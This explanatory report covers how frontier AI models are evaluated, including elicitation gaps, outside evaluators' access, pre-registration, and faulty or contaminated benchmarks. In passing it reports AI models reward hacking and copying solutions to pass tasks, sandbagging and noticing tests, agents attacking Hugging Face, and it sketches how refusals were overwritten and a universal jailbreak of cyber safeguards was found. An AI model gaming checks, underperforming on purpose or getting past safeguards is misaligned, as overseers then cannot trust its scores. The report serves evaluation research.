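# Elicitation standards and third-party access in frontier AI evaluations

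## What frontier evaluations are for and why their results can mislead

A frontier evaluation is a test of one of the most capable AI models of its time, usually to find out whether the model could do serious harm or help a person do it. Testers give the model a task, such as finding a security hole in a piece of software or troubleshooting a laboratory procedure, and score its performance. AI companies run these tests on their own models, and governments and a few nonprofits also test companies' models. The results help a company decide whether to release a model and what protections to add.

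Companies have to test their models because they do not choose each of a model's abilities. In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) warned that a developer could end up with a model skilled in deception, hacking or weapons design without seeking those skills. The group, which included people from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, tied evaluation to decisions about whether and how to train a model, whether and how to deploy it, what to tell outsiders, and how tightly to secure it. They said a bad enough result should delay a planned training run or pause one already under way. By "extreme" they meant harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

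Developers often link scores to decisions through capability thresholds, which are levels of ability they name in advance, promising to add safeguards or restrict a model once it reaches them. In the *GPT-5.6 August Update*, for example, OpenAI judged that neither of two new models had reached its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, so it kept its existing safeguards. Some thresholds are much more exact than others. For skill at finding software vulnerabilities, *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) offers as possible thresholds a test score, the number of flaws a model finds from a known list, or something as loose as "high-school level performance".

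Thresholds make it important that low scores are accurate. When a model scores below the threshold, the company carries on as before, so nobody acts on an ability that the test missed.

### Who runs the tests

Developers do much of the testing themselves. Shevlane and colleagues thought nothing could replace this because a company's own researchers know the model's design and have deeper access to it than outsiders do. But a company also has a release date to meet and a stake in the results, so there is a case for third-party evaluators, which are bodies outside the developer that test its models or review its evidence.

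METR, a nonprofit, tests how well models carry out long tasks on their own. It takes no payment, though companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic give it free access to their models. Apollo Research concentrates on scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developer to pursue an unintended goal. Governments also have their own testers, and the best documented is the UK AI Security Institute (called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025). It covers chemical, biological and cyber misuse, autonomous agents, effects on society, and the strength of safeguards. As a state body, it can draw on national security expertise that a nonprofit lacks. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, an account of its first year, the institute considered the science too young for any outside test to certify a system as safe.

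Several of these evaluators may test the same model. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI listed the American and British government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and a firm called Pattern Labs among its outside testers. It said that assessors of its o3 model received early checkpoints (snapshots of the model before it was finished) as well as the final launch candidates.

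OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes two alternatives to having outsiders run the company's experiments. Subject experts can test a model with their own scenarios, as biologists did with GPT-5, or evaluators can review the company's method. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI trained it towards harmful skills to see how dangerous it could become. Few outside groups have the computing infrastructure to repeat such an experiment, so METR and others criticised the design, and OpenAI changed parts of it.

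### What a model can do, what it tends to do, and what its safeguards stop

Evaluators ask different kinds of question, and a good deal of confusion comes from reading the answer to one as the answer to another.

A capability test is meant to measure what a model can do. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) borrows a definition from philosophy: a system has a capability when it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". Testers can observe only how the model performed, so they have to infer its competence. A model that fails may lack the skill, but it may also have had a poor prompt or no suitable tool, or it may have refused.

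Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) ran into refusals early in the work for *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, METR's first full report. One task was to obtain a student's university password with a phishing email (the student had consented). The developers had trained GPT-4 and Claude to refuse unethical requests, so the models kept stopping. Each time, a human overseer replaced "I cannot complete this task" with "I will make a plan to accomplish this task" and let the model continue. In one phishing run this happened ten times, about 6% of everything the agent did. This crude fix suited the team's purpose, which was to measure ability rather than willingness. Evaluators today can sometimes get a helpful-only model, which its developer has trained to answer any request, including harmful ones.

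Propensity tests measure what a system tends to do, which *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) distinguishes from its capabilities, or what it can do. The two are hard to separate because propensities also affect task performance. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) measured propensities such as risk aversion and the habit of giving opinions on subjects one knows nothing about. Among systems with similar capabilities, differences in these propensities led to predictable differences in how well they performed. A model with excellent communication skills but little inclination to manipulate will tend to do worse at persuasion, and someone who looked only at its persuasion score could mistake this for a lack of skill.

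Apollo Research mostly does work of this kind. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes one test in which Apollo gave GPT-5.5 reason to think that high scores might block its deployment, then checked whether it would fail on purpose. The model kept answering correctly, but its written reasoning often showed signs that it suspected it was being tested.

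Safeguard tests check whether the filters, monitors and refusals around a model withstand deliberate attempts to bypass them. Experts at the UK institute attacked GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards and found a universal jailbreak, a single attack pattern that elicited forbidden material for every malicious request OpenAI had supplied.

These tests need different set-ups, even on the same model. OpenAI runs its capability tests at maximum reasoning effort to get an upper bound. It runs tests of disallowed content at the lowest reasoning settings it deploys, because most people use the product that way. A refusal is a good result in a safeguard test but an invalid data point in a capability test.

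### From chatbot tests to agent tests

Older evaluations treated a model as a chatbot. The tester asked a question, and a person or program graded the model's answer. Evaluators still use such tests, which are quick and cheap, but many of the worrying tasks take dozens or hundreds of steps, so evaluators test the model as an agent on those.

For example, the agents that Kinniment and colleagues built run in a loop. A program sends the model a goal and a list of available actions. The model writes some reasoning and then a next action, such as running a command or opening a web page. The program carries out the action, adds the outcome to the running record, and sends the whole record back to the model. The loop ends when the model submits an answer or the run gets hopelessly stuck.

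That surrounding program, together with its prompts, tools, memory and rules for retrying, is the harness. Small choices in it matter. When the record grew too long for the model to read, METR's simplest harness deleted the oldest actions. A more elaborate one let the model delegate parts of the task to new copies of itself. METR tried four agents on 12 tasks, ranging from a search for a password in a file system to the phishing attack, and the agents completed only the easiest tasks. METR did not take this as a limit on GPT-4 or Claude, because it had tested only four particular agents, and somebody with a better harness, or the means to train the model further, might build a more dangerous agent from the same models.

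Later results support this. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better on its cyber ranges, simulated networks for practising attacks, when the harness summarised earlier work instead of leaving it out. The token budget, the amount of text a model may read and produce in one attempt, also affects performance. When the UK institute raised the budget on its own cyber range from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59% and was still climbing at 100 million. A model may therefore have no single true score. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a capability claim that omits how testers elicited the capability is only a claim about a testing configuration.

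Agent tests have also produced the field's best-known unit, METR's time horizon. It is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes at a stated success rate. The newsletter Understanding AI reports METR's estimates that GPT-4, in March 2023, could handle tasks that take a person about 4 minutes, and that Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, could handle tasks that take 12 hours. The model may take far less time than the person, or more.

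### How results mislead

An evaluation can mislead by testing a model below its ability. Evaluators call this shortfall the elicitation gap, the difference between the performance they measured and what the same model could reach with better prompts, tools, budget or further training. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, reports that two researchers raised a model's performance on a public cybersecurity benchmark by up to 20 times, using tools and step-by-step reasoning among other techniques. Testing the model without these techniques would have greatly understated what an attacker could do with it.

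The DeepMind team's standard is to put in roughly the effort that a motivated bad actor would. The team concedes that there is always some further way to improve a score, so nobody can say exactly when to stop. The UK institute said in its account of 2024 that it had a long way to go before it could claim to come near the limit of a model's abilities. The practical danger is that a company could release a model with light safeguards, and some months later a stranger could publish a method that brings out an ability the tests missed.

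A score can also fail to measure the intended skill. METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes were reward hacking, in which the model gets credit by exploiting a flaw in the task or its scoring, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours once METR discounted them, according to OpenAI. Contamination also inflates scores, because the model has seen the answers in its training data or found them through a web search during the test. Faulty tasks can push scores up or down, and sandbagging, in which the model deliberately underperforms, lowers them. Because these errors run in both directions, an evaluator can't make a result cautious simply by adding a safety margin.

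Readers outside the company may be unable to tell a good result from a bad one. Companies have sound reasons for keeping some information secret. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. But evaluators who get access also face limits. OpenAI requires its assessors to sign non-disclosure agreements, and it reviews and approves what they publish for both confidentiality and accuracy. Evaluators are also short of time. The UK institute estimated in 2024 that a light round of automated tests takes one to two weeks, including checks and reporting, and that the deepest testing takes several weeks. Yet Apollo Research complains in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that, until recently, outsiders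 often got only the final version of a model, shortly before release.

Poor access makes the other problems worse. An evaluator who cannot read the full record of a run will struggle to spot reward hacking in it. An evaluator who can test only the public version of a model, which refuses some requests, will probably underestimate what the model can do.

### From informal pilots to embedded evaluators

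METR's list of evaluations begins with GPT-4 and Claude in March 2023, when the group was still ARC Evals, a team within the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. People called this work an audit, but METR later objected. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes the evaluations as informal pilots under non-disclosure agreements. METR had no right to tell outsiders what it had found, and there was no formal expectation that its findings would inform the decision to deploy. The team had early versions of GPT-4 but could not fine-tune them, and it never had the version OpenAI launched, which could handle longer inputs and solved problems better. The first outside test of this kind already had most of the faults that reformers now complain about.

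Institutions followed quickly. The British government's institute started building up its evaluations in November 2023 and was testing models before release by 2024. In December 2023, ARC Evals became a separate nonprofit called METR. METR's list resumes in August 2024 with GPT-4o and runs to Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. Most entries are partnerships with the developer. The exceptions are the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen, which METR tested without their developers' involvement.

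Around 2025, the focus of evaluation began to widen from the model to the company using it. A company may use a model internally for months before the public sees it, and the danger during that time depends on the company's monitoring and controls as much as on the model. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) therefore set out a plan to assess each company as a whole. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in early 2026 on the risks from AI agents working inside AI companies, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part.

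OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research argued that no test of a finished model could have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. The attack led the leading companies to pledge publicly, in September 2026, "employee-like access" for embedded evaluators, outsiders who work within the developer. Anthropic began with a team from METR in October. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November with four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Within two days, safety researchers were complaining in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the access fell far short of an employee's.

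## State what the evaluation is meant to show

Before building a test, an evaluator has to decide what claim the result will support, because different claims need different tests. In its May 2026 playbook, OpenAI sorts these claims into three kinds.

A capability claim is a claim that a model can do some type of task when the set-up draws out its strongest credible performance. The evaluator should give the model the tools, harness and budget that a capable user would reasonably have, and may tune all of them to that model. If performance is still rising at the largest budget tested, the score is only a lower bound on the model's capability.

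A comparison claim is that one model does better than another under the same conditions. If an evaluator spends a month tuning prompts for one model and an afternoon on its rival's, the difference in scores may only reflect the extra tuning. The evaluator therefore keeps the tasks, scoring and budget fixed, and runs the models in the same harness or a small set of harnesses chosen in advance. METR takes this approach with its time horizon measurements. When it enlarged its task suite and moved to new testing software, it retested models under the new set-up to keep the numbers comparable. However, a shared harness may suit a model badly and understate its ability.

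A safeguard claim is that a model's protections hold against a particular kind of attacker, so the evaluator has to attack as well as that attacker could. When the UK institute broke GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, its experts used OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to build a harness that carried the successful attack pattern from turn to turn and continued it after blocks. Testers who just typed prompts by hand might have missed how serious the weakness was, and their result would have supported only a claim about simple prompting. Conversely, testers with an unrealistically large budget can make an attack look more likely or severe than it is.

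OpenAI leaves claims about propensity out of this scheme, because researchers still need to learn how the choice of harness affects them.

### From a threat to a threshold

Even a well-matched test measures something harmless in order to learn about something harmful. Evaluators will not ask a novice to make a real pathogen, for example, so they must infer the risk from a safer task. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) examines what must be true for each step of that inference to hold. It identifies different conditions for misuse, where a person does harm with the model's help, and for autonomy, where the model does harm by itself.

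The evaluator lists the threats a model could pose, such as helping an untrained person make a dangerous virus, and assumes the list is complete. A complete list may be achievable for misuse, since evaluators and their expert advisers only have to think of everything a malicious person would think of, though this is hard if that person works for a state. An autonomous model might find a route to harm that no human has noticed.

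**Precursor ability.** Developers also want a warning before a dangerous model exists, so they look for abilities that should appear earlier than the dangerous one. For example, a model will probably manage basic programming before it can write complicated code with a hidden back door. This approach assumes that the dangerous ability requires the precursor. That assumption looks safe for programming, but researchers have no good general method for telling which abilities will come first. An evaluator who only wants to know whether the current model is dangerous can skip this link.

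A **proxy task** is a safe task that stands in for the dangerous one. Using it assumes that a model which fails the proxy would also fail at the real task. If the model could cause the harm another way, a low score doesn't show that it is safe. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) propose checking a proxy by how well it predicts performance on similar tasks that researchers can safely run. Their suggested minimum is modest, since a proxy would need to predict only just over a quarter of the variation in new data.

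When evaluators score a model on a proxy task, they assume that the elicitation was adequate. For misuse, they can build in a margin by testing a helpful-only model, which they may also fine-tune, while the public gets only monitored access to the ordinary version. That margin disappears if anyone can download the model. For autonomy, there is no attacker whose elicitation they can exceed, so evaluators would have to come close to the model's true limit, even though the model may be deliberately underperforming. Barnett and Thiergart could not see how anyone would justify claiming to have done so.

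The developer compares the score with a threshold and acts on the result. If the threshold is meant as a warning, this assumes that models will reach it before they gain the dangerous ability, with a gap wide enough for a round of testing. Barnett and Thiergart measure this gap in training compute, and they know of no way to predict its size or show that it exists. The developer must also track everything else that improves models, such as better data and algorithms, and accurately forecast the combined effect.

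Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make developers publish and defend these assumptions, and to halt development where the defence fails. Since they also think that many of the assumptions can't currently be well justified, applying their rule strictly would stop a good deal of frontier work. But the list is useful even to people who reject the rule, because it gives them specific questions to ask when a company reports a low score.

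### Showing that a model can, and showing that it cannot

One genuine success is enough to show that a model can sometimes do a task. It is harder to show that the model can't, because any failure might result from the prompt, the tools or the budget.

A low score on a proxy task is reassuring only if causing the real harm requires the ability being tested. Treating a high score as a sign of danger assumes that this ability is nearly enough on its own to cause the harm, which is rarely true of what a written test measures.

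The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body, describes three common ways developers argue that a model's abilities are safe enough. The cheapest is to show that the model is weaker than one already judged safe. This stops working at the frontier, where each new model tends to be stronger than the last. A developer can also show that the model fails to remove a bottleneck, a step that experts think stops most would-be attackers. The most laborious and expensive method is to simulate a large part of the attack with human participants, some with the model and some without. A simulation is more convincing because it doesn't depend on anybody having picked the right bottleneck.

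The evidence an evaluation needs depends on how much harm a wrong conclusion would do. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that overlooking a dangerous ability does more harm than a false alarm, so researchers should reverse the usual priorities of behavioural science. They should choose the smallest effect that would matter for safety, such as a fivefold rise in people's performance, and recruit enough participants to have at least a 95% chance of detecting it. To show safety, they would need an equivalence test, which checks whether the data exclude every effect beyond a limit set beforehand. They could not treat a finding of "no significant difference" as evidence of safety.

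False alarms do harm too. Filters that block dangerous biology questions also block some legitimate scientists, and a company that rushes to add safeguards may have to delay its release. Missing a real danger is worse when the company can't correct the mistake. Luca Righetti, writing for METR (2026), thinks a few months at higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely and the company can still tighten the model's safeguards. The company can't tighten them once it has published the weights.

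### What a high biology score says about novices

In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialties. The worry was that such a model could guide a novice through laboratory work that normally takes years of training.

While models scored below experts, companies could use biology tests to help rule out this danger, reasoning that a model that answered poorly would also teach poorly. Once models overtook the experts, the tests could no longer serve that purpose. But a high score didn't establish the danger either, because it showed only that the model could answer a question an expert had already worded correctly. A novice has to know what to ask, notice when the answer is wrong, and then do the work by hand. The test material may also be clearer than what people see in the lab. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle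 everyday wet-lab science*, which introduced a new benchmark in November 2026, warns that images and charts chosen for scientific papers may lack the ambiguity of everyday results.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether large language models (LLMs) help novices with laboratory work. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the newest LLMs from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in a real laboratory on tasks that model making a virus from its genetic sequence. They got safety training and a four-hour lesson in using LLMs, but no protocols. The staff who judged their samples did not know which group had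 produced them.

The main outcome was completion of three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with LLMs completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). Biology specialists and skilled forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%.

The result does not rule out that the models helped. Active Site, which ran the trial, writes in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that with so few successes, one or two lucky participants could have changed the result. The confidence interval runs from about a quarter of the internet group's success rate to 2.6 times that rate. This counts against a fivefold effect but is consistent with a doubling, or with the ratio of a little over two to one that the forecasters expected. Hong and colleagues calculated afterwards that if LLMs had doubled the odds of success, a trial like theirs would have had only a 36% chance of detecting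 it.

Other parts of the data suggest that LLMs helped somewhat. People with LLMs got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. When the researchers pooled all the tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that LLMs raised success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how low the completion rates were, so it deserves less weight than the planned one, but I would not dismiss these results.

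The result also covers only one group of users and one generation of models. It does not show what experts could do with LLMs, or what novices could do with more practice; 40% of the LLM group never uploaded an image to the model. Hong and colleagues caution against using the result as an estimate of "worst-case frontier risk". In some ways the real task would be harder than the trial, where participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials or join the steps into one project. Righetti, a senior author of the trial, says nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate the effect outside the laboratory.

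In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) later reanalysed the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks for one core task and found that the models had often given wrong advice. This is a likely explanation for the trial's low success rate, which many readers had taken as proof that hands-on skill was the barrier. The original coding suggested that 56 of the 77 people in the LLM group had chosen the right materials. According to the notebooks, only 29 used a combination of materials and a method that could have worked, and 12 of those (41%) succeeded. The people with bad plans might have failed at the bench even with workable ones. But 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, so a new trial could well find a larger effect.

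Such trials are slow. This one cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. Righetti suggests running trials about twice a year to check the quicker tests that companies use for each release.

### Writing the plan down first

The trial also shows why it helps to fix the claim in advance. Among participants who attended nearly every session, 79.7% of the LLM group succeeded at growing cells, one of the core tasks, against 62.5% of the internet group, a statistically significant difference. Someone who wanted an alarming headline could have led with that result. But Hong and colleagues had pre-registered the trial by filing their plan with a time-stamped public registry before participants began, and the plan named the three-task sequence as the main outcome.

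*PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, turns this practice into a protocol for AI evaluations. The evaluator sets the goals, designs the evaluation and writes a project plan, then registers all of it, publicly or privately, before collecting data. After analyzing the data and drawing conclusions, the evaluator files a final report alongside the plan and explains every departure from it. The protocol is mainly meant to prevent selective reporting, in which a company runs many tests and publishes only the flattering results.

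An evaluator might object that elicitation can't be fully planned in advance like a drug trial, because people often learn how to get the best out of a model by watching it fail. Restricting them to prompts and tools listed beforehand would weaken elicitation and produce falsely low scores, which is the more dangerous error.

Registration does not forbid changes, so the objection is weak. Carro and colleagues allow deviations and exploratory analysis as long as readers can tell them from what was planned. Hong and colleagues made several such changes. They eased an entry requirement on the second day because so few people were passing, and they lowered the bar for success on one task after the study ended, but before they knew which participants had used LLMs. They disclosed both changes.

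How strict the plan should be depends on the claim. If an evaluator improvises and the model genuinely succeeds, the success counts even if the plan didn't include that approach. Improvisation does much more harm to a comparison between models, because extra effort on one model makes the comparison unfair. For a claim that a model lacks an ability, the evaluator can't register every prompt in advance, but can register how long the team will try, what access it will have, and what score would trigger safeguards. Otherwise a company with a release date can stop trying once it sees a reassuring score. Carro and colleagues also suggest naming in advance which tests are for use during development and which are for the final model. Evaluators could then explore freely on the development tests and leave the final tests untouched until the model is ready.

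Some plans are too sensitive to publish, since a detailed account of a bioweapons test could help the wrong people. Vaccaro and colleagues propose that government AI institutes hold these plans in a restricted registry and arrange an independent review before data collection starts. It is still uncertain how much any of this would improve AI evaluations. Carro and colleagues illustrate their protocol by fitting it to five existing studies and one hypothetical example, so support for it comes mainly from experience in medicine and psychology.

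## Check the tasks before trusting the score

A registered plan commits an evaluator to a set of tasks, but the tasks may still be faulty. Most capability scores come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed method of scoring. In 2026, audits found faulty tasks in three prominent benchmarks on which companies had been reporting scores, two in programming and one in mathematics. At least a sixth of the tasks were faulty in the best benchmark, and about two-fifths in the worst.

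### Broken tasks

SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests whether a model can repair real software. It uses resolved issues (reports of bugs or missing features) from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The model gets the issue and the code from before the repair, and writes its own repair. A program then runs two sets of tests that the model never sees. One set checks the repair, and the other checks that the rest of the software still works.

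The benchmark reuses tests that the projects' own programmers wrote to check one particular repair, so a different repair can be correct and still fail. In one task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the issue, so a model that picks another name scores zero. In another, the tests check three bugs that the original programmer fixed together, but the issue describes only one of them.

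OpenAI tried to remove such tasks in 2024. It had 93 developers screen 1,699 tasks, with three reviewers for each, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o solved 33.2% of these, according to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*. By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the slowdown came from the models or the tasks.

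OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the audit that followed. It covered the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had failed to solve consistently over 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any problem they flagged. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required details of one particular solution. In 18.8%, they checked for features the issue never mentioned, and the other 5.1% had assorted faults.

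The 59.4% of 138 tasks comes to about 82, or 16.4% of the full 500. If a model with no inside knowledge fails all 82 and the other 418 are sound, its highest possible score is 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. The record of 80.9% was only about 14 tasks short of that, so the slowdown is weak evidence about the models. If a company had set a capability threshold at 85%, such a model could never have crossed it.

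Either assumption could be wrong. OpenAI described the flawed tasks as extremely difficult or impossible, and o3 may have solved some of them on some runs. A model might guess the required function name from the project's naming conventions, so the true ceiling may be higher. The audit also left out the 362 tasks that o3 solved consistently. Some of those may have tests so lax that a wrong repair passes, or o3 may have memorized the answers.

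A score above 83.6% therefore suggests that the model passed some tasks whose descriptions left out something the tests required. It doesn't prove that the model cheated. An evaluator should read those passes one by one, and can do so before the total reaches 83.6%. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks, worth 6.2 points, that OpenAI had judged almost impossible.

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified, audited it, and sells models that compete on it, so an outside check matters. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI progress, had earlier estimated the error rate at only 5–10%, or 25 to 50 tasks. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page, though the older estimate is still there.

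OpenAI advised developers to switch to SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks drawn from similar sources. The next day, a post on the forum LessWrong, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, reported an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks, done with help from Claude. The most common fault was lax tests. One task asked the model to let people register for a website without an email address, but both of its tests supplied one. Other tests rejected correct answers, including some that the benchmark had copied from a buggy version of one project. A commenter who had audited the whole set judged 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable, and had reported this to the benchmark's maintainers but got no reply.

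OpenAI published its own audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, in July 2026. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious, and two separate reviews then checked the flagged tasks. In the first, AI agents ran the code and investigated failed attempts, and a researcher made the final decision. That review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the public tasks). In the second, five engineers examined each task, and the review found 249 broken tasks (34.1%). OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and withdrew its recommendation. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter didn't flag, so the true figure could be higher.

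The best score on these 731 tasks was 80.3%, or about 587 passes. The lower count of broken tasks leaves 531 sound ones, so at least 56 of the passes were on broken tasks. Lax tests can explain about 30 of those, since the same review found them in 4.1% of the benchmark. That leaves at least 26 passes on tasks with misleading or incomplete descriptions or overly strict tests, or 36 by the engineers' counts. Models evidently pass some tasks that reviewers call broken, which is a good reason to treat the 83.6% figure for SWE-bench Verified only as a warning line.

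Some of those passes may have come from lucky guesses, memory or copying. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the ranking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models took solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

### Errors in the answer key

A benchmark that experts write from scratch can also contain errors. More than 60 mathematicians helped create FrontierMath, a set of original problems that typically take a specialist hours or days to solve. Other mathematicians reviewed every problem. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) reported in *FrontierMath* that second reviews of a random sample found errors in about 1 problem in 20.

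The true rate was about eight times that. In May 2026, Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, posted a notice on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Human reviewers then went through the set. The changelog in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed, or 42% of the original 350. Epoch audited its own work, and outsiders can't easily repeat the audit because nearly all the problems are secret.

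Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that all models scored higher on the corrected set, while their ranking stayed similar. This suggests that the old version had been marking right answers wrong for every model. If so, the old scores could still be used to compare models, but not to judge how much mathematics any one of them could do.

The size of the rise is harder to establish. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a consultancy's article that relies partly on a secondary leaderboard, reports that GPT-5.5 scored about 35% on the hardest tier before the correction and 72.5% after. That is about 13 more problems solved, but Epoch corrected only 12 in that tier. Luck or a change of settings probably explains part of the increase.

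The hidden errors had already misled Epoch. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) found that models had solved 165 of the 290 problems in the main tiers at least once. It estimated that unlimited further attempts would raise this share to 70% at most, allowed 10% for faulty problems, and concluded that about 20% were probably beyond the models of the time. Epoch later corrected or removed 128 of the 300 problems in those tiers, almost the same share as the 125 of 290 that no model had solved. The two groups are not necessarily the same, since a model can solve a problem despite a small error in it, but much of that 20% may have been problems with bad answer keys.

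### Contamination

Public benchmarks are the most exposed to inflated scores from contamination, because developers train models on public code and text.

OpenAI first suspected contamination when it looked into GPT-5.2's 31 surprising passes. The tests for one of these tasks required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue did not explicitly ask for. The model's chain of thought included a detail from the project's release notes, that this parameter had probably been added around version 4.1 of the software. Memorized details like this help most on broken tasks, because they supply requirements that the description left out.

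OpenAI then gave GPT-5 the full details of every task, including the original repair, and told it to probe three other models for knowledge of the tasks. It had 15 turns to try different prompts on Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and a chat version of GPT-5.2. A judge model rated how much task-specific detail came out, and for the worst cases a second judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't given the answer away. Gemini reproduced an issue and its repair from little more than the task's reference number, and Claude quoted a programmer's comment word for word. All three models had been trained on at least some of the tasks. OpenAI published examples but no rate, so the audit doesn't show how much memorization raised the models' scores.

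Reciting a task shows that a model has been exposed to it, but a model that can't recite the task may still have benefited from exposure, so evaluators need other checks. They can compare scores on tasks published before and after the model's knowledge cutoff, when its training data ends. They can also hold back part of a benchmark. OpenAI paid for 300 FrontierMath problems and, under the terms that Besiroglu and colleagues set out, had the solutions to all but 50. An OpenAI model that did much better on the 250 problems with solutions than on the 50 without would look contaminated. But with only 50 problems held back, chance could plausibly explain a gap of less than about 15 points.

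Contamination during the test, when a model looks up the answers, is easier to prevent. Epoch runs SWE-bench Verified without network access and deletes the part of each project's history that postdates the issue, because it contains the human-written fix.

Contamination alone can't make a model look weaker than it is. If a model fails sound tasks it has already seen, the failure is, if anything, more convincing, provided the evaluators elicited its ability properly.

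### Running out of hard tasks

Good tasks also become less informative as models improve. When FrontierMath appeared in November 2024, no model solved more than 2% of it, but by June 2026 the best had reached 87% on the main tiers. A benchmark is saturated when the best models pass nearly everything. Its score then gives only a minimum for their ability, which biases estimates downward and hides differences between models.

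METR's time horizon shows how this happens. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from how long each task takes humans, and the 50% horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. To locate that point, METR needs tasks that the model often fails, and for the newest models those are very long.

Only five of the 228 tasks in METR's suite take a person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. When Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached that range in 2026, METR called measurements there unstable and declined to give precise estimates. With only five tasks, luck alone could make a model look far stronger or weaker than it is. A model with an even chance on each task has a three-in-eight chance of passing either at least four of them or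 at most one.

The human times are uncertain too. METR's suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR timed people on only five of them and relied on estimates for the rest, according to its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). Doubling the number of these long tasks did reduce the uncertainty in Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon, lowering the upper bound from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times.

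Short tasks add almost no information at this level. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 passed 98% of the 82 tasks that take people up to four minutes. The post calls the problem easy to fix and recommends that METR buy more tasks of 16 hours to five days. METR says it is working on longer tasks. "Easy" seems optimistic, though, because a single human attempt at a 16-hour task takes two working days of an expert's time, and long tasks give their writers more chances to make the mistakes described above.

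An evaluator can check for saturation by sorting the tasks by difficulty and looking for a level at which the best model mostly fails. If there is no such level, the suite is saturated. A plateau in the total score is weak evidence of saturation by itself, because broken tasks can also cause one, as they seem to have done on SWE-bench Verified.

### Whether the test measures the ability it names

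People may read too much into a score even when the tasks are sound, fresh and difficult. This is a problem of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. Readers often take a programming score as a sign that a model can do a programmer's job, although the tests only check whether the code behaves as expected.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) had four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, review AI-written repairs that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. They would have rejected many of them. The study was small, covering three of the 12 projects and 95 of the 500 issues, and a maintainer may reject working code because it would be hard to maintain. Still, many passing repairs clearly fall short of professional standards. The tasks are also modest. The original human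 repairs in the sample changed about 17 lines of code on average, compared with more than 500 in an earlier METR study.

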